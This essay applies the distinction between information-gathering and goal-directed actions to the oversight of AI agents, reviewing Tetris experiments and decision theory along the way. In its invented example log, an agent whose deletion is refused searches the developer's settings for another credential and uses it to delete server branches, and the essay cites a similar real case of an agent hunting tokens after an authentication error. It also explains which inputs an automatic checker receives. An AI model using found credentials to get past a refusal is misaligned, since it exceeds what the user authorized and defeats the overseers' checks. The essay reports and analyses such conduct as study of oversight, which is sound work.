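# Telling information-gathering actions from goal-directed actions when overseeing AI agents

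## The distinction and why overseers might use it

The main function of an epistemic action is to improve the thinking of whoever performs it, by uncovering information or making information easier to use. The main function of a pragmatic action is to bring a goal in the world closer. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew this distinction in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) to explain how people play a video game. It also matters for supervising AI systems that act on their own. Such a system looks some things up and changes others, and supervising it would take much less effort if overseers could let the lookups through without close review and concentrate on the changes. To do that, they need to be able to tell the two apart in a record of what the system did.

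### Agents, tool calls and logs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

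A tool call is an agent's request to run a function. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, `Read` opens a file, `Grep` searches file contents, `Edit` changes a file and `SendMessage` sends a message to another agent, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. `Bash` runs shell commands, the kind a person types into a terminal. One `Bash` call may list a folder and the next may erase it, so the tool's name is a poor guide to what a call did.

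A log is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, and some logs contain more. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists user prompts, approval decisions and tool results among the events that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can export. Some reviewers work from much less. The checking program in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and removes the tools' outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

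That checker is an overseer, which here means any person or program that reviews an agent's actions before or after they run. For coding agents, the overseer used to be the user, who clicked "approve". In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default overseer, in place of the user, for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

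A permission rule sets in advance what happens to a given kind of call. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules, and deny rules take precedence over the others. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the program around the model enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can shape what the model attempts but not what the program permits. A user might, for instance, always allow an agent to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

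### What Kirsh and Maglio meant

In their more exact 1994 definition, Kirsh and Maglio call an action epistemic when its primary function is to improve cognition by reducing the memory a mental computation takes, the number of steps in it, or the probability of an error. Their everyday examples include leaving a key in a shoe or tying a string round a finger as a reminder. Someone about to assemble furniture partly sorts the nuts and bolts to save searching later. A hiker scouts unfamiliar ground before deciding where to camp. A novice chess player physically moves a piece while considering a move, because replies are easier to spot on the board than in the head.

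Pragmatic actions primarily serve to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. Kirsh and Maglio complained that theories of planning had studied almost nothing else. Those theories treated an action as a transformation of the world and could not explain moves that help the player without bringing the goal nearer. Kirsh and Maglio recorded many such moves in the game Tetris.

The word "primary" matters in both definitions because one action can serve both functions at once. Kirsh and Maglio concede that it is often hard to prove which function a person acted for, but they hold that the two are logically distinct and that in some cases only the epistemic explanation is plausible. They add that the value of an epistemic action depends on the computation the agent is carrying out at that moment. This is a problem for an overseer, because a log of tool calls records the agent's outward moves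 and at best a partial account of the reasoning behind them.

### "Epistemic" is wider than "information-gathering"

Of the everyday examples, only the scouting hiker learns something new. The person with the key in the shoe already knew about the key, and sorting the bolts only rearranges them. An information-gathering action is therefore an epistemic action that obtains information the agent did not have. Other epistemic actions rearrange or store what the agent already has.

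Language-model agents take both kinds of action. In *The "think" tool*, the software developer Simon Willison described an Anthropic tool that only appends a thought to the log. According to the description given to the model, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database", so calling it is an epistemic action that gathers no information. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies Kirsh and Maglio's idea to such agents and likewise counts making notes, sorting alternatives and drawing diagrams as epistemic actions, alongside searching and experimenting.

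*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Kirsh and Maglio but uses "epistemic action" more narrowly, to mean an information-gathering action that reduces uncertainty about the current state of the environment, such as a driver checking the blind spot before changing lanes. This definition is harmless in that example but riskier in oversight, because the actions it leaves out often involve writing data. An agent that saves a summary to a file or re-sorts a spreadsheet to compare rows has changed something without learning a new fact. An overseer who equates "epistemic" with "looking things up" may well misclassify such an action as a step towards the goal.

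### Why the distinction attracts overseers

Agents make far more calls than anyone can check. For one study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection at the University of Washington, holds 665,453 agent steps from Claude and Codex, where each step is one call to the model. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions from permission prompts each working day.

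People supervise AI agents less closely as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, likely in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Even so, a person who inspected every call would spend nearly all of their effort on calls that someone could undo.

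An obvious way to reduce the work of oversight is to allow reads automatically and review changes. In Claude Code's manual mode, where the user approves actions, the agent can read project files without approval but must ask before edits and most shell commands. Under the Codex setting that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls "untrusted", only known-safe read operations run automatically. Such rules sort calls by their effect on a file or system, not by what the agent wanted from them, so they do not directly separate epistemic actions from pragmatic ones.

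### Purpose and effect

An overseer can classify an agent's calls by purpose, using Kirsh and Maglio's distinction, or by effect. A read-only action leaves the state of the system it addresses unchanged, while a state-changing action creates, alters, deletes or sends something. Both information-gathering and goal-directed actions can be read-only or state-changing.

| | Read-only | State-changing |
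|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | Reading a file to learn its contents | Restarting a test service to see what fails |
| **Pragmatic** | Fetching a patient's record because the user asked for it | Deleting a branch of a code project |

Reading a file and deleting a branch are easy cases because their purpose and effect match. Reading is meant to gather information and changes nothing, while deleting is meant to change something and does. Restarting the test service is harder to classify because it is a probe, an action that changes something in order to see how it responds. The agent restarts it to learn something, but nobody can use the service for about a minute.

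The example of the patient's record has a counterpart in real use. When Anthropic grouped similar tool calls, one group retrieved and displayed medical records for the users who requested them. For an assistant in a clinic, showing the record is the job, so the fetch is pragmatic even though it leaves the database unchanged. Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10. The medical records calls averaged 4.4, and a group of calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons and could not rule out that some of the calls were simulated. The order is still believable, because showing someone's medical history to the wrong person can't be undone the way a faulty deployment usually can.

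People who work on agent security already encounter this distinction. OpenAI observes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and that defenders have to work out why. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in 2025 by the US standards agency NIST after a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies agents' tools in two separate tables. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action, with internet search under perception and scratchpads and memory under reasoning. The other sorts them by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether the environment is trusted.

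An action's effect is usually easier to establish from a log than its purpose, because someone can look up what a command does. Purpose, as Liu and colleagues put it, "is not visible in an action's surface form". Few overseers have everything that Liu and colleagues think a usable record would have to include: the decision the agent was facing, the evidence it had before and after the call, and how it expected the call to change that evidence.

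### An example log

One incident in Anthropic's internal records began when a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a code project, and it can exist on a developer's machine, on the team's shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

In a longer, invented version, a developer asks an agent to clean up a project's old branches and files and then show the largest remaining files. The agent makes ten calls. "Disputed" marks labels that two careful readers could disagree on.

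| Call | What the agent runs | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `git branch --all --sort=committerdate`, which lists every branch by age | Epistemic | Read-only |
| 2 | `git fetch --prune`, which updates the local record of the server's branches and drops entries for branches that no longer exist there | Disputed | Disputed |
| 3 | `ls -lS`, which lists the project's files, largest first | Epistemic | Read-only |
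| 4 | Writes the names of twelve candidate branches to a scratch file outside the project | Epistemic | State-changing |
| 5 | `git push --dry-run origin --delete old-login`, which tests whether a deletion would go through; the server refuses the agent's credentials | Epistemic | Read-only |
| 6 | `grep -r TOKEN ~/.config`, which searches the developer's settings for another credential | Disputed | Read-only |
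| 7 | `mv old_reports /tmp/`, which moves a folder out of the project | Disputed | State-changing |
| 8 | `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, to see whether anything needed the folder | Epistemic | Disputed |
| 9 | Deletes the twelve branches from the server, using the credential from call 6 | Pragmatic | State-changing |
| 10 | `ls -lS` again, to show the developer the largest files left | Pragmatic | Read-only |

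Call 2 is debatable in both purpose and effect. One reader will say the agent was updating its information before choosing what to delete, and another that removing dead entries is part of the cleanup the developer asked for. The call changes the local record but not the server, so whether it counts as changing anything depends on which system the reader considers. The tests in call 8 are similarly debatable, since many test suites write temporary files or add rows to a test database.

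Call 7 is a probe if the agent intends to put the folder back should the tests fail, and a half-finished deletion if not. The command would look the same either way. Call 6 seems epistemic because the agent learns from it whether another credential exists, but it also gives the agent a way past a refusal. Anthropic has recorded a similar case, in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. An overseer who saw the calls without their outputs would miss the refusal at call 5, which is the best clue to the purpose of call 6.

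Calls 3 and 10 are exactly the same command. The agent ran call 3 to find candidates for deletion and call 10 because the developer had asked to see the result. An overseer can tell them apart only by that request and their places in the sequence.

A rule based only on effect would allow the credential search and stop the agent from writing a list in a scratch file. A rule based on purpose would allow the scratch file and stop the harmless listing at the end, but applying it to the credential search would require guesswork. Both rules would stop call 9 for review. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the deletion falls within the authorization scope, the set of things the user has permitted the agent to read or change, and neither label is enough to settle that. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the real deletion were that the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible,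 and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

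## Experiments on people playing Tetris

A game of Tetris leaves a much simpler log than the clean-up of a code project. The player has four commands and an obvious goal, and the spot where each piece lands shows where the player finally wanted it. Even so, two groups of cognitive scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from such logs. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that skilled players make many keystrokes to help themselves think. A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute sorted keystrokes by fixed rules and concluded that the best players make hardly any keystrokes of this kind.

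### Players turn pieces more than a plan requires

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid. Kirsh and Maglio's version used a grid 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can move a piece left or right, turn it by 90 degrees, or drop it straight to the bottom. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when incomplete rows clog the screen. A piece falls one square about every 200 milliseconds (ms) at first and every 100 ms at top speed, so players have good reason not to waste moves. Kirsh and Maglio reasoned that if people act in order to think even under this pressure, they probably do so almost everywhere.

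Kirsh and Maglio's software recorded the timing of every keystroke and the state of the game. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), their preliminary report, used data from more than 30 people playing six games. For comparison, they wrote RoboTetris, a program that plays the way people would if a conventional theory of thinking were correct. It forms a picture of the screen, then encodes the falling piece and the outline of the settled pieces as corners and junctions. It then searches for the best place to put the piece and works out the shortest series of keystrokes to get it there. It starts moving the piece only after completing all these steps.

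The model predicts that a player who plans first should turn a piece with four orientations 1.5 times on average. Pieces enter in a random orientation, so such a piece is equally likely to need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, and (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. The average could differ if players chose the final orientation to suit the starting one, but a player who did that to save keystrokes would average less than 1.5. Players turned each type of piece more often than the model predicted. They also started too soon to fit a model in which players plan first. They began turning pieces in earnest 400 to 600 ms after a piece appeared, and occasionally turned one within 100 ms, when part of it was still off the screen.

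Kirsh and Maglio rejected one defense of the conventional account, that the extra turns are false starts by players who begin moving on their best guess and correct it as they go. First, a player who has not yet seen the shape has no guess to act on. Second, false starts take time to correct. Pieces in their version of Tetris turned in one direction only, so a player who overshot needed one to three more turns, which took between 75 and 750 ms. They argued that a well-adapted player would wait for a better guess.

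### Turning a piece to see it, or to compare it

Their best evidence about rotation comes from the first moments of a piece's fall. At medium speed, some pieces take about half a second to come fully into view. Rotating a piece reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 ms sooner.

Some pieces look alike when only their lowest squares are visible but enter in different columns, so a player sensitive to the column can tell them apart. Others match in both appearance and column, so nobody can tell which piece has arrived. Players were more likely to turn these ambiguous pieces early. They turned the pieces that differed by column early no more often than pieces they could identify by appearance alone, yet no player, when interviewed, reported noticing that the columns differed. If players turned pieces early only to start positioning them sooner, they would have no reason to treat the ambiguous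 pieces differently. Players turned pieces early more often when a turn would give them more information, which is good evidence that they did so to identify the pieces.

Once the whole piece is in view, turning it can still save mental work. A player deciding where a piece fits could imagine it in each orientation or simply turn it and look. Kirsh and Maglio report that a physical turn can take as little as 100 ms and estimate that a mental turn of 90 degrees takes 800 to 1,200 ms. The estimate for mental turns comes from a pilot test with three players, one intermediate, one advanced and one expert. Each saw pairs of shapes side by side and pressed a button to say whether they were the same shape or mirror images. Players took longer to answer when the angle between the two shapes was larger.

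The researchers calculated that physical rotation still saved a clear amount of time after they added 200 ms for choosing the right key. The size of the saving is uncertain, partly because there were only three players. The estimate for mental rotation also seems to include the time to look at both shapes and press the button. The 100 ms figure for physical rotation is close to the fastest keystroke they recorded, while the average gap between keystrokes was about 250 ms.

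They proposed several more uses for a turn, mostly as hypotheses, such as prompting the memory of a shape or making a match visible at a glance. Turns made in the middle of a piece's fall are hard to interpret. In the 1992 data, one player's quick double turns of L-shaped pieces clustered between 800 and 1,600 ms, about when the player was working out what the piece was, but the same turns may also have been bringing the piece into position.

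### Moving a piece to the wall and back

The clearest epistemic action in the study is moving a piece sideways to the wall and back without turning it. Players did this before about 1% of drops. Kirsh and Maglio explain that a player who is unsure which column a piece is in can move it to the wall, where its position is certain, and count keystrokes back to the intended column. The player could have judged the column by eye, so the check mainly makes that judgement more reliable.

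In the wall routine, players moved a piece away from the column where it belonged, over to the wall, and then back. Moving the piece away cannot be a step towards placing it. It might be a slip, but slips should not depend on how far the piece has left to fall, and players used the routine more often before long drops. A check is more useful then, because people judge alignment less accurately over longer distances.

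| Skill of player | Average height of ordinary drops (squares) | Average height of drops after the wall routine (squares) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 13.18 | 19.04 |
| Advanced | 13.69 | 19.33 |
| Expert | 15.65 | 20.05 |

The two averages differ significantly at every level of skill. (The article's text gives experts about 13 and 19 squares, but its table lists those figures for the less skilled players.) The heights also count against another explanation, that the player first wanted the piece at the wall and then changed plans. The piece keeps falling during a detour, so drops after a change of plan should on average start lower than others, but these started four to six squares higher.

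The piece ends up in the column it started from, so comparing the board before and after the routine would reveal almost nothing. Kirsh and Maglio proposed that a theory of planning should record what the player knows as well as where the pieces are, because otherwise the routine looks like a waste of time.

### Whether extra moves grow with practice and repay their cost

The 1994 data did not show that better players make more epistemic actions. Two years later, Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* reported on two beginners who had each practised for about 20 hours. Maglio and Kirsh counted a turn as extra if it was not on the shortest path between the piece's starting and final positions. They used only the slow parts of each game, to avoid comparing slow early games with fast later ones.

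The paper gives detailed results for one player, LA, who made extra turns with 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% at the intermediate stage, and 7% at the end. LA also got faster, as people usually do with practice, so the extra turns did not reflect a general decline.

Maglio and Kirsh tested two more mundane explanations for LA's extra turns. They argued that if LA's finger had slipped, extra turns should have been equally common for every shape, but they were not. This argument is a little weak, because a shape that needs more turns also gives more chances to slip. If LA had mistaken pieces for their mirror images, extra turns should have been more common when the mirror image would have fitted and the actual piece would not, but they were no more common in those cases.

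The timing is more informative. LA normally settled on an orientation after about 1,130 ms. Extra turns came mostly when the piece had reached its final orientation much earlier, at 676 ms for one shape. LA may have kept turning the piece while deciding where to put it, as the researchers suggest. LA may also have picked one spot, tried for another and returned to the first, but the paper does not test this.

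Maglio and Wenger (2002), in *On the Potential of Epistemic Actions for Self-Cueing*, found that seeing a shape in several orientations can help people recognise and use it. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, then tested whether an extra look at a piece is worth the keystrokes, using 15 students and a simplified version of the game. Each trial showed five to seven falling pieces for 250 ms each, followed by a test piece above a board. The student had to decide whether the test piece would fit, either as it was or after one turn. In some trials, an earlier piece previewed the test piece, the board or both. Students answered in 528 ms on average with a preview and 673 ms without one.

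The researchers also estimated how much thinking a student could do per unit of time. They used the hazard function, h(t) = f(t) / S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of answering at time t and S(t) is the probability of not having answered by then. This is the rate at which students still working on the problem finish it at time t. A preview raised this rate by about 38%.

To estimate the time lost by turning a piece just to look at it, Maglio and colleagues measured how long students took to press a key when prompted without warning. They doubled this time, since a player must usually turn the piece back, and expressed the result as a percentage of a 4.4-second trial. The percentage benefit was larger than the percentage of time lost, and the difference was greatest when several pieces came between the preview and the test.

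The margin is smaller in milliseconds, since the preview saved 145 ms and two keystrokes at the fastest pace in the 1994 recordings take about 150 ms. The conclusion therefore depends on treating the percentage increase in thinking speed as comparable to the percentage increase in trial length. The experimenters also supplied the previews, so the students did not turn anything to get them. The experiment makes it plausible that players benefit from extra turns, but it is not direct evidence that they make extra turns for that reason.

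### Sorting keystrokes without knowing intentions

Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) studied epistemic actions under a later name, "complementary actions", in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*. Like an overseer of an AI agent, they had detailed recordings of what people did but no access to what those people intended. They wrote rules that a program could apply to the log, to keep their own hunches out of the classification.

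The players came from two tournaments with cash prizes at a convention for fans of science fiction, anime and video games. The researchers collected 173 complete games from 59 people, whose best qualifying scores ranged from 867 points to 236,305. The software logged the game's state at every frame, so the researchers could replay each game exactly. They treated the fall of one piece as an episode and wrote three rules for sideways movement (translation) and two for rotation.

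| Rule | Pattern that counts as possibly epistemic | What else may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient translation | The piece moves both left and right | Slips, indecision, changes of plan |
| Medium translation | The piece goes all the way to a wall and then reverses | Changes of plan |
| Strict translation | The piece goes to a wall and then no more than three squares back | Some changes of plan |
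| Both-rotations | The piece turns both clockwise and counterclockwise | Errors, indecision, changes of plan |
| Over-rotation | The piece turns in one direction more than 3 times (L, J and T shapes), more than once (S, Z and I) or at all (square) | Errors, indecision, changes of plan |

The square piece looks the same after every rotation, so a player who rotates it almost certainly does so by mistake. Destefano and colleagues counted these rotations anyway because they were rare.

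A change of plan was the hardest explanation to rule out. In one example, a player moves a T-shaped piece three squares to the right, then sends it all the way to the left, turning it three times on the way. The first three moves took the piece away from where it ended up, but they gave the player no useful information about the left side of the board. The player probably saw a decent place on the right, started towards it and then noticed a better one on the left. The place on the right matched more edges of the piece, but the one on the left completed two rows and earned 100 points.

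Kirsh and Maglio had rejected a similar explanation, false starts, arguing that a well-adapted player would wait for a better guess. But the T-piece example only requires a player who takes the first acceptable option and keeps looking, as people under time pressure often do.

In a second example on the same board, the player turns the T-shaped piece, moves it to the right wall and brings it back three squares. This could be the wall check from 1994, but the player could equally have decided to place the piece against the wall and then thought of a better move. The keystrokes are identical either way, and even the strict rule would count them as possibly epistemic. None of the three translation rules accounts for the height of the drop, which was the best evidence in 1994 that players were checking.

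The number of possible epistemic movements found in the same keystroke log depended heavily on the rule used. The best game in the collection scored 1,023,941 points over 1,281 pieces. The lenient rule flagged 8% of those pieces (about 100), while the medium and strict rules flagged none. The over-rotation rule flagged one piece, and the both-rotations rule flagged five.

The relation to skill was more consistent. Under the lenient and over-rotation rules, the rate first rose with skill and then fell steeply. Under the medium and strict rules, the rate was no higher than 2% of pieces for anyone who scored more than 100,000 points. Destefano and Gray (2007), in *Use of Complimentary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, had already reported such a decline using data from an earlier tournament, contradicting the 1996 finding.

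Both findings may be correct. Destefano and colleagues infer that someone with 20 hours of practice would belong in one of the lowest two of their five skill groups, though this is a guess because the earlier papers give little information about players' scores. LA's rise from 4% to 7% would then be the early part of a curve that later turns down. They also concede that changes of plan might follow the same curve, because players have more attention to spare for spotting better places once they have mastered the controls.

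Even so, they call their claim that experts engage in very few such actions "rock solid". This seems fair for visible detours, because the rules tend to overcount them and the totals are still low. The papers also disagree less about wall checks than their titles suggest. Kirsh and Maglio found wall checks before only about 1% of drops, which is compatible with a ceiling of 2%.

### What a count of extra keystrokes can miss

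The number of extra turns counted depends on what the researcher treats as the shortest path. In *The “cognitive speed-bump”*, Lindstedt and Gray (2020) compared ten novices, ten regional champions and ten world championship players on a version of Tetris with a button for each direction of turning. For pieces with four orientations, novices averaged 1.13 unnecessary presses per piece, regional champions 0.76 and world championship players 0.02.

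Many of these presses probably came from habit. Novices and regional champions mostly used one button, so they sometimes pressed it three times when one press of the other would have been enough. If all four final orientations are equally likely, a player needs 1.5 presses on average with one button and (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1 with both. The habit alone would therefore produce half an unnecessary press per piece, with no epistemic purpose. Using one button does spare the player from deciding which way to rotate. World-class players paused to make that decision, taking 126 ms to start on a piece with four orientations and 57 ms on a square.

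Keystroke records also miss the information players gather by looking. Tournament Tetris shows the next piece in a small window, which players can read without pressing a key. Berry (2023), in *No Next Box, No Experts*, studied a side event at the 2018 world championship where the organisers switched this window off. Eleven players who also competed in the main event averaged 6,457 points without the window and 465,371 with it. This was a one-off event without experimental controls, but the difference is very large. These players' most valuable information-gathering did not appear in their keystrokes, so a low count of epistemic keystrokes among experts does not mean that they gather little information.

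The Rensselaer researchers looked for evidence outside the keystroke log. Destefano and Gray proposed tracking players' eyes to separate changes of plan from genuine checks. Sibert and Gray (2019), in *When Experts Err*, combined eye tracking with a computer model of good play. When a player and the model chose different placements, they examined where the player had looked to see whether the player had missed a better option, made a true error or deliberately accepted a worse placement as part of a longer-term strategy.

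### One keystroke with two labels

Some of the disagreement is about how to classify an action, which more data would not settle. Both groups accept that players turn a half-hidden piece to find out what it is, but Kirsh and Maglio call this a clear epistemic action, while Destefano and colleagues call it primarily pragmatic.

They start from the precise 1994 definition, under which an epistemic action makes a mental computation easier or more reliable. They point out that before the turn, the player has no computation to simplify, because the shape is unknown and thinking can't reveal it. The turn makes planning possible, so it is part of any good plan for placing the piece quickly. On this view, a complementary action must replace something the player could have done mentally.

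That position is coherent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily mean by gathering information. A hiker scouting for a campsite, one of Kirsh and Maglio's own examples, cannot find one by thinking either. Their article also describes epistemic actions more broadly, as actions that uncover information that is "hidden or hard to compute mentally". Early rotation clearly fits this description but only arguably fits the exact definition. The choice of definition also affected the data, because the Rensselaer version displayed each piece whole from the start, so nobody could make an early rotation. The count that declined with expertise therefore left out the type of rotation for which the 1994 evidence is strongest.

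Loader (2012) makes a more general objection in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*. Loader finds the Tetris work valuable but thinks the two categories overlap so much that the distinction is in some way problematic. Loader suggests that the two terms may not classify actions in the same way, and that "pragmatic" may name a distinct type of action only in a weak sense.

In the wall routine, for example, the player makes the check in order to put the piece in the right column, so the check serves the goal of the game. If "pragmatic" means "serving a goal", it applies to the check and to nearly everything else people do on purpose. If it means "bringing the piece physically closer to its place", it excludes the check but still includes many turns that help the player think. "Epistemic" is also too broad, since people learn something from almost any action they take.

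Kirsh and Maglio partly answered this objection by acknowledging that one action can serve both functions. For example, turning a piece in the direction it needs to go may also help the player identify it. They also suggested that an action has two values, one physical and one informational. This answers much of the objection, but it means giving up a strict division of actions into two categories. A keystroke, or a tool call such as the credential search in the example log, can score highly on both values.

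### From keystrokes to other agents' logs

The most convincing results in these experiments are differences in rates. Players turned ambiguous pieces early more often than other pieces, and they checked against the wall more often before long drops. Someone with many runs of an AI agent could look for similar patterns. If the agent searched more when a request was vague than when it was precise, its searches would probably be for gathering information. But such a pattern would be of little help to an overseer deciding whether to allow or block a single search, just as the drop heights do not settle whether one particular trip to the wall was a check.

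Researchers could identify extra moves in Tetris because they knew the final position of each piece and could calculate the shortest way there. Even so, extra moves caused by the one-button habit could be mistaken for moves that helped the player think. Most work lacks such a baseline. For example, nobody can calculate the shortest series of tool calls for tidying up a code project, and a call that looks unnecessary may only reflect the agent's usual way of working.

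The human rates may not apply to other kinds of agent. People turn pieces on the screen partly because turning them mentally is slow. The program RoboTetris does not need to do this, and the version that Kirsh and Maglio described in 1992 cleared 876 rows on average, against 93 for human experts, although a program does not share a person's limits on speed. A language model has different strengths and limits, so its epistemic actions may be more or less common than a person's and may take other forms.

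The experiments provide no evidence on whether epistemic actions are safer than pragmatic ones. All the disputed moves changed a piece's position, including those that players made only to learn or check something. A mistaken move lost the player a fraction of a second or, at worst, a game. Nobody else depended on the board, so the researchers never had to ask whether a player should have permission to move a piece just to see what would happen.

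## Formal accounts of gathering information and changing the world

Decision theorists can calculate the value of an action taken just to see what happens. They work out what the resulting information is worth to an agent that has a choice to make, then subtract what the agent gives up to get it. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that an agent acted to find something out. It also shows what an overseer would need to know before making that claim about a particular tool call.

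### What information is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out a measure of the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes it as the reward a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty. This equals the expected value of deciding with perfect information minus the expected value of deciding without it.

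Suppose an agent tidying a server finds a directory that is unused with probability 0.8. Deleting it gains 10 if it is unused and loses 100 if a service still depends on it, while leaving it gives 0. Deleting it has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12, so an agent that must decide now should leave it alone. An agent with perfect information would delete the directory only if it were unused, for an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. The information is therefore worth 8 − 0 = 8, and the agent should not gather it if doing so would lose more than 8.

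The agent might get this information by reading the server's access records. Assume that the records settle the question and that the time spent reading them counts as a loss of 1. The agent might instead block access to the directory for a minute and see whether anything fails. The time spent on this probe also counts as a loss of 1, and if a service depends on the directory, the probe briefly stops that service, which does 15 in harm.

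| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) | −12 |
| Leave the directory | | 0 |
| Read the records, then decide | 8 − 1 | 7 |
| Block access briefly, then decide | 8 − 1 − (0.2 × 15) | 4 |

The agent should read the records. If it cannot access them, the probe is still worth 4, which is better than doing nothing. An overseer who blocks a harmless read may therefore leave a disruptive probe as the agent's best option. The calculation does not include permission, so an agent that only maximised this value would not ask for it.

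The result also depends on whose losses the agent's payoffs include. If the outage hurts other people and the payoffs leave out that harm, the agent subtracts 1 for the probe and gets a net payoff of 7, the same as for the read.

Whether the agent should read first also depends on what it already believes. With these payoffs, deleting without looking breaks even when the probability that the directory is unused is 10/11, or about 0.91. Reading first is the best choice only when that probability is between 0.10 and 0.99. Below that range the agent should leave the directory alone without looking, and above it the agent should delete without looking.

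Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. For example, a quick search of configuration files might find a reference to the directory half the time when a service uses it, and never otherwise. Finding no reference raises the probability that the directory is unused from 0.80 to 0.89, which is still too low to justify deletion. The agent will leave the directory either way, so the search has no value, even though the agent would learn something from it. A search that detected 90% of uses would be worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.02 × 100) = 6.

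For longer tasks, Wei measures the value of information by comparing an agent that will use what it observes with one that plans as if it never will. The same comparison works for a single call. An agent that had to ignore the answer would expect −1 from reading the records and −4 from the probe, so it would do neither. Both calls are epistemic for the agent that can use the answer, in the exact sense that it would not make them if it couldn't.

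The comparison also separates the value of each call's information from the value of its direct effects, much as Kirsh and Maglio suggested for moves in Tetris. Information contributes 8 to both the read and the probe, while direct effects contribute −1 to the read and −4 to the probe. The two calls serve the same purpose equally and differ only in what they do to the server. Some calls would be worth making even if the agent never saw the result, and worth more if it did, so they are epistemic to a degree.

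### Planning without separate categories

The directory example allows one look and one decision, but agents usually look, act and look again. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent doing this in a world whose state it cannot see directly. The version in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, has sets of states, actions and observations. It specifies the probability T that an action leads from one state to another, the probability O of each observation after an action, and the reward for each action in each state.

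The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability to every possible state of the world. After taking action a and observing o, its new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over every state s the world might have been in. The agent first predicts where its action will have led, then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

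This model does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because "in general, every action has both types of effect". For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions reaches its destination later, and a robot that keeps driving and crashes learns that it was in a dead end. A single calculation finds the best plan by accounting for the information each action provides, its reward and its effect on the world.

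Their tiger problem shows how the right action depends on the agent's belief. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door gives +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

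For an agent with no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected value of −45. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected value of (0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 100) = −6.5. In the long run, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, when it is about 97% sure. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five. An overseer who thought a fourth or fifth round of listening excessive would be right about the agent with 85% accuracy but wrong about the one with 65% accuracy.

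The best action also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With exactly two actions left, it should listen first regardless of what it believes, because opening a door moves the tiger and makes what it has learned useless.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state contains everything relevant in the agent's history. An overseer could therefore, in principle, calculate an ideal agent's beliefs from the starting belief, the probabilities T and O, and a full record of actions and observations. Anthropic's automatic checker lacks the observations because it receives tool calls without their outputs. Nobody has the full table of probabilities for an ordinary software project either.

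### Steering and probing with one signal

Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots and thermostats, met this problem decades before anyone built language-model agents. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) credits Feldbaum's 1960 work with the concept of the dual effect, which means that an input changes a system's state and also produces a response that helps the controller estimate things it cannot observe. For instance, turning up an unfamiliar heater warms the room and shows how quickly the heater works.

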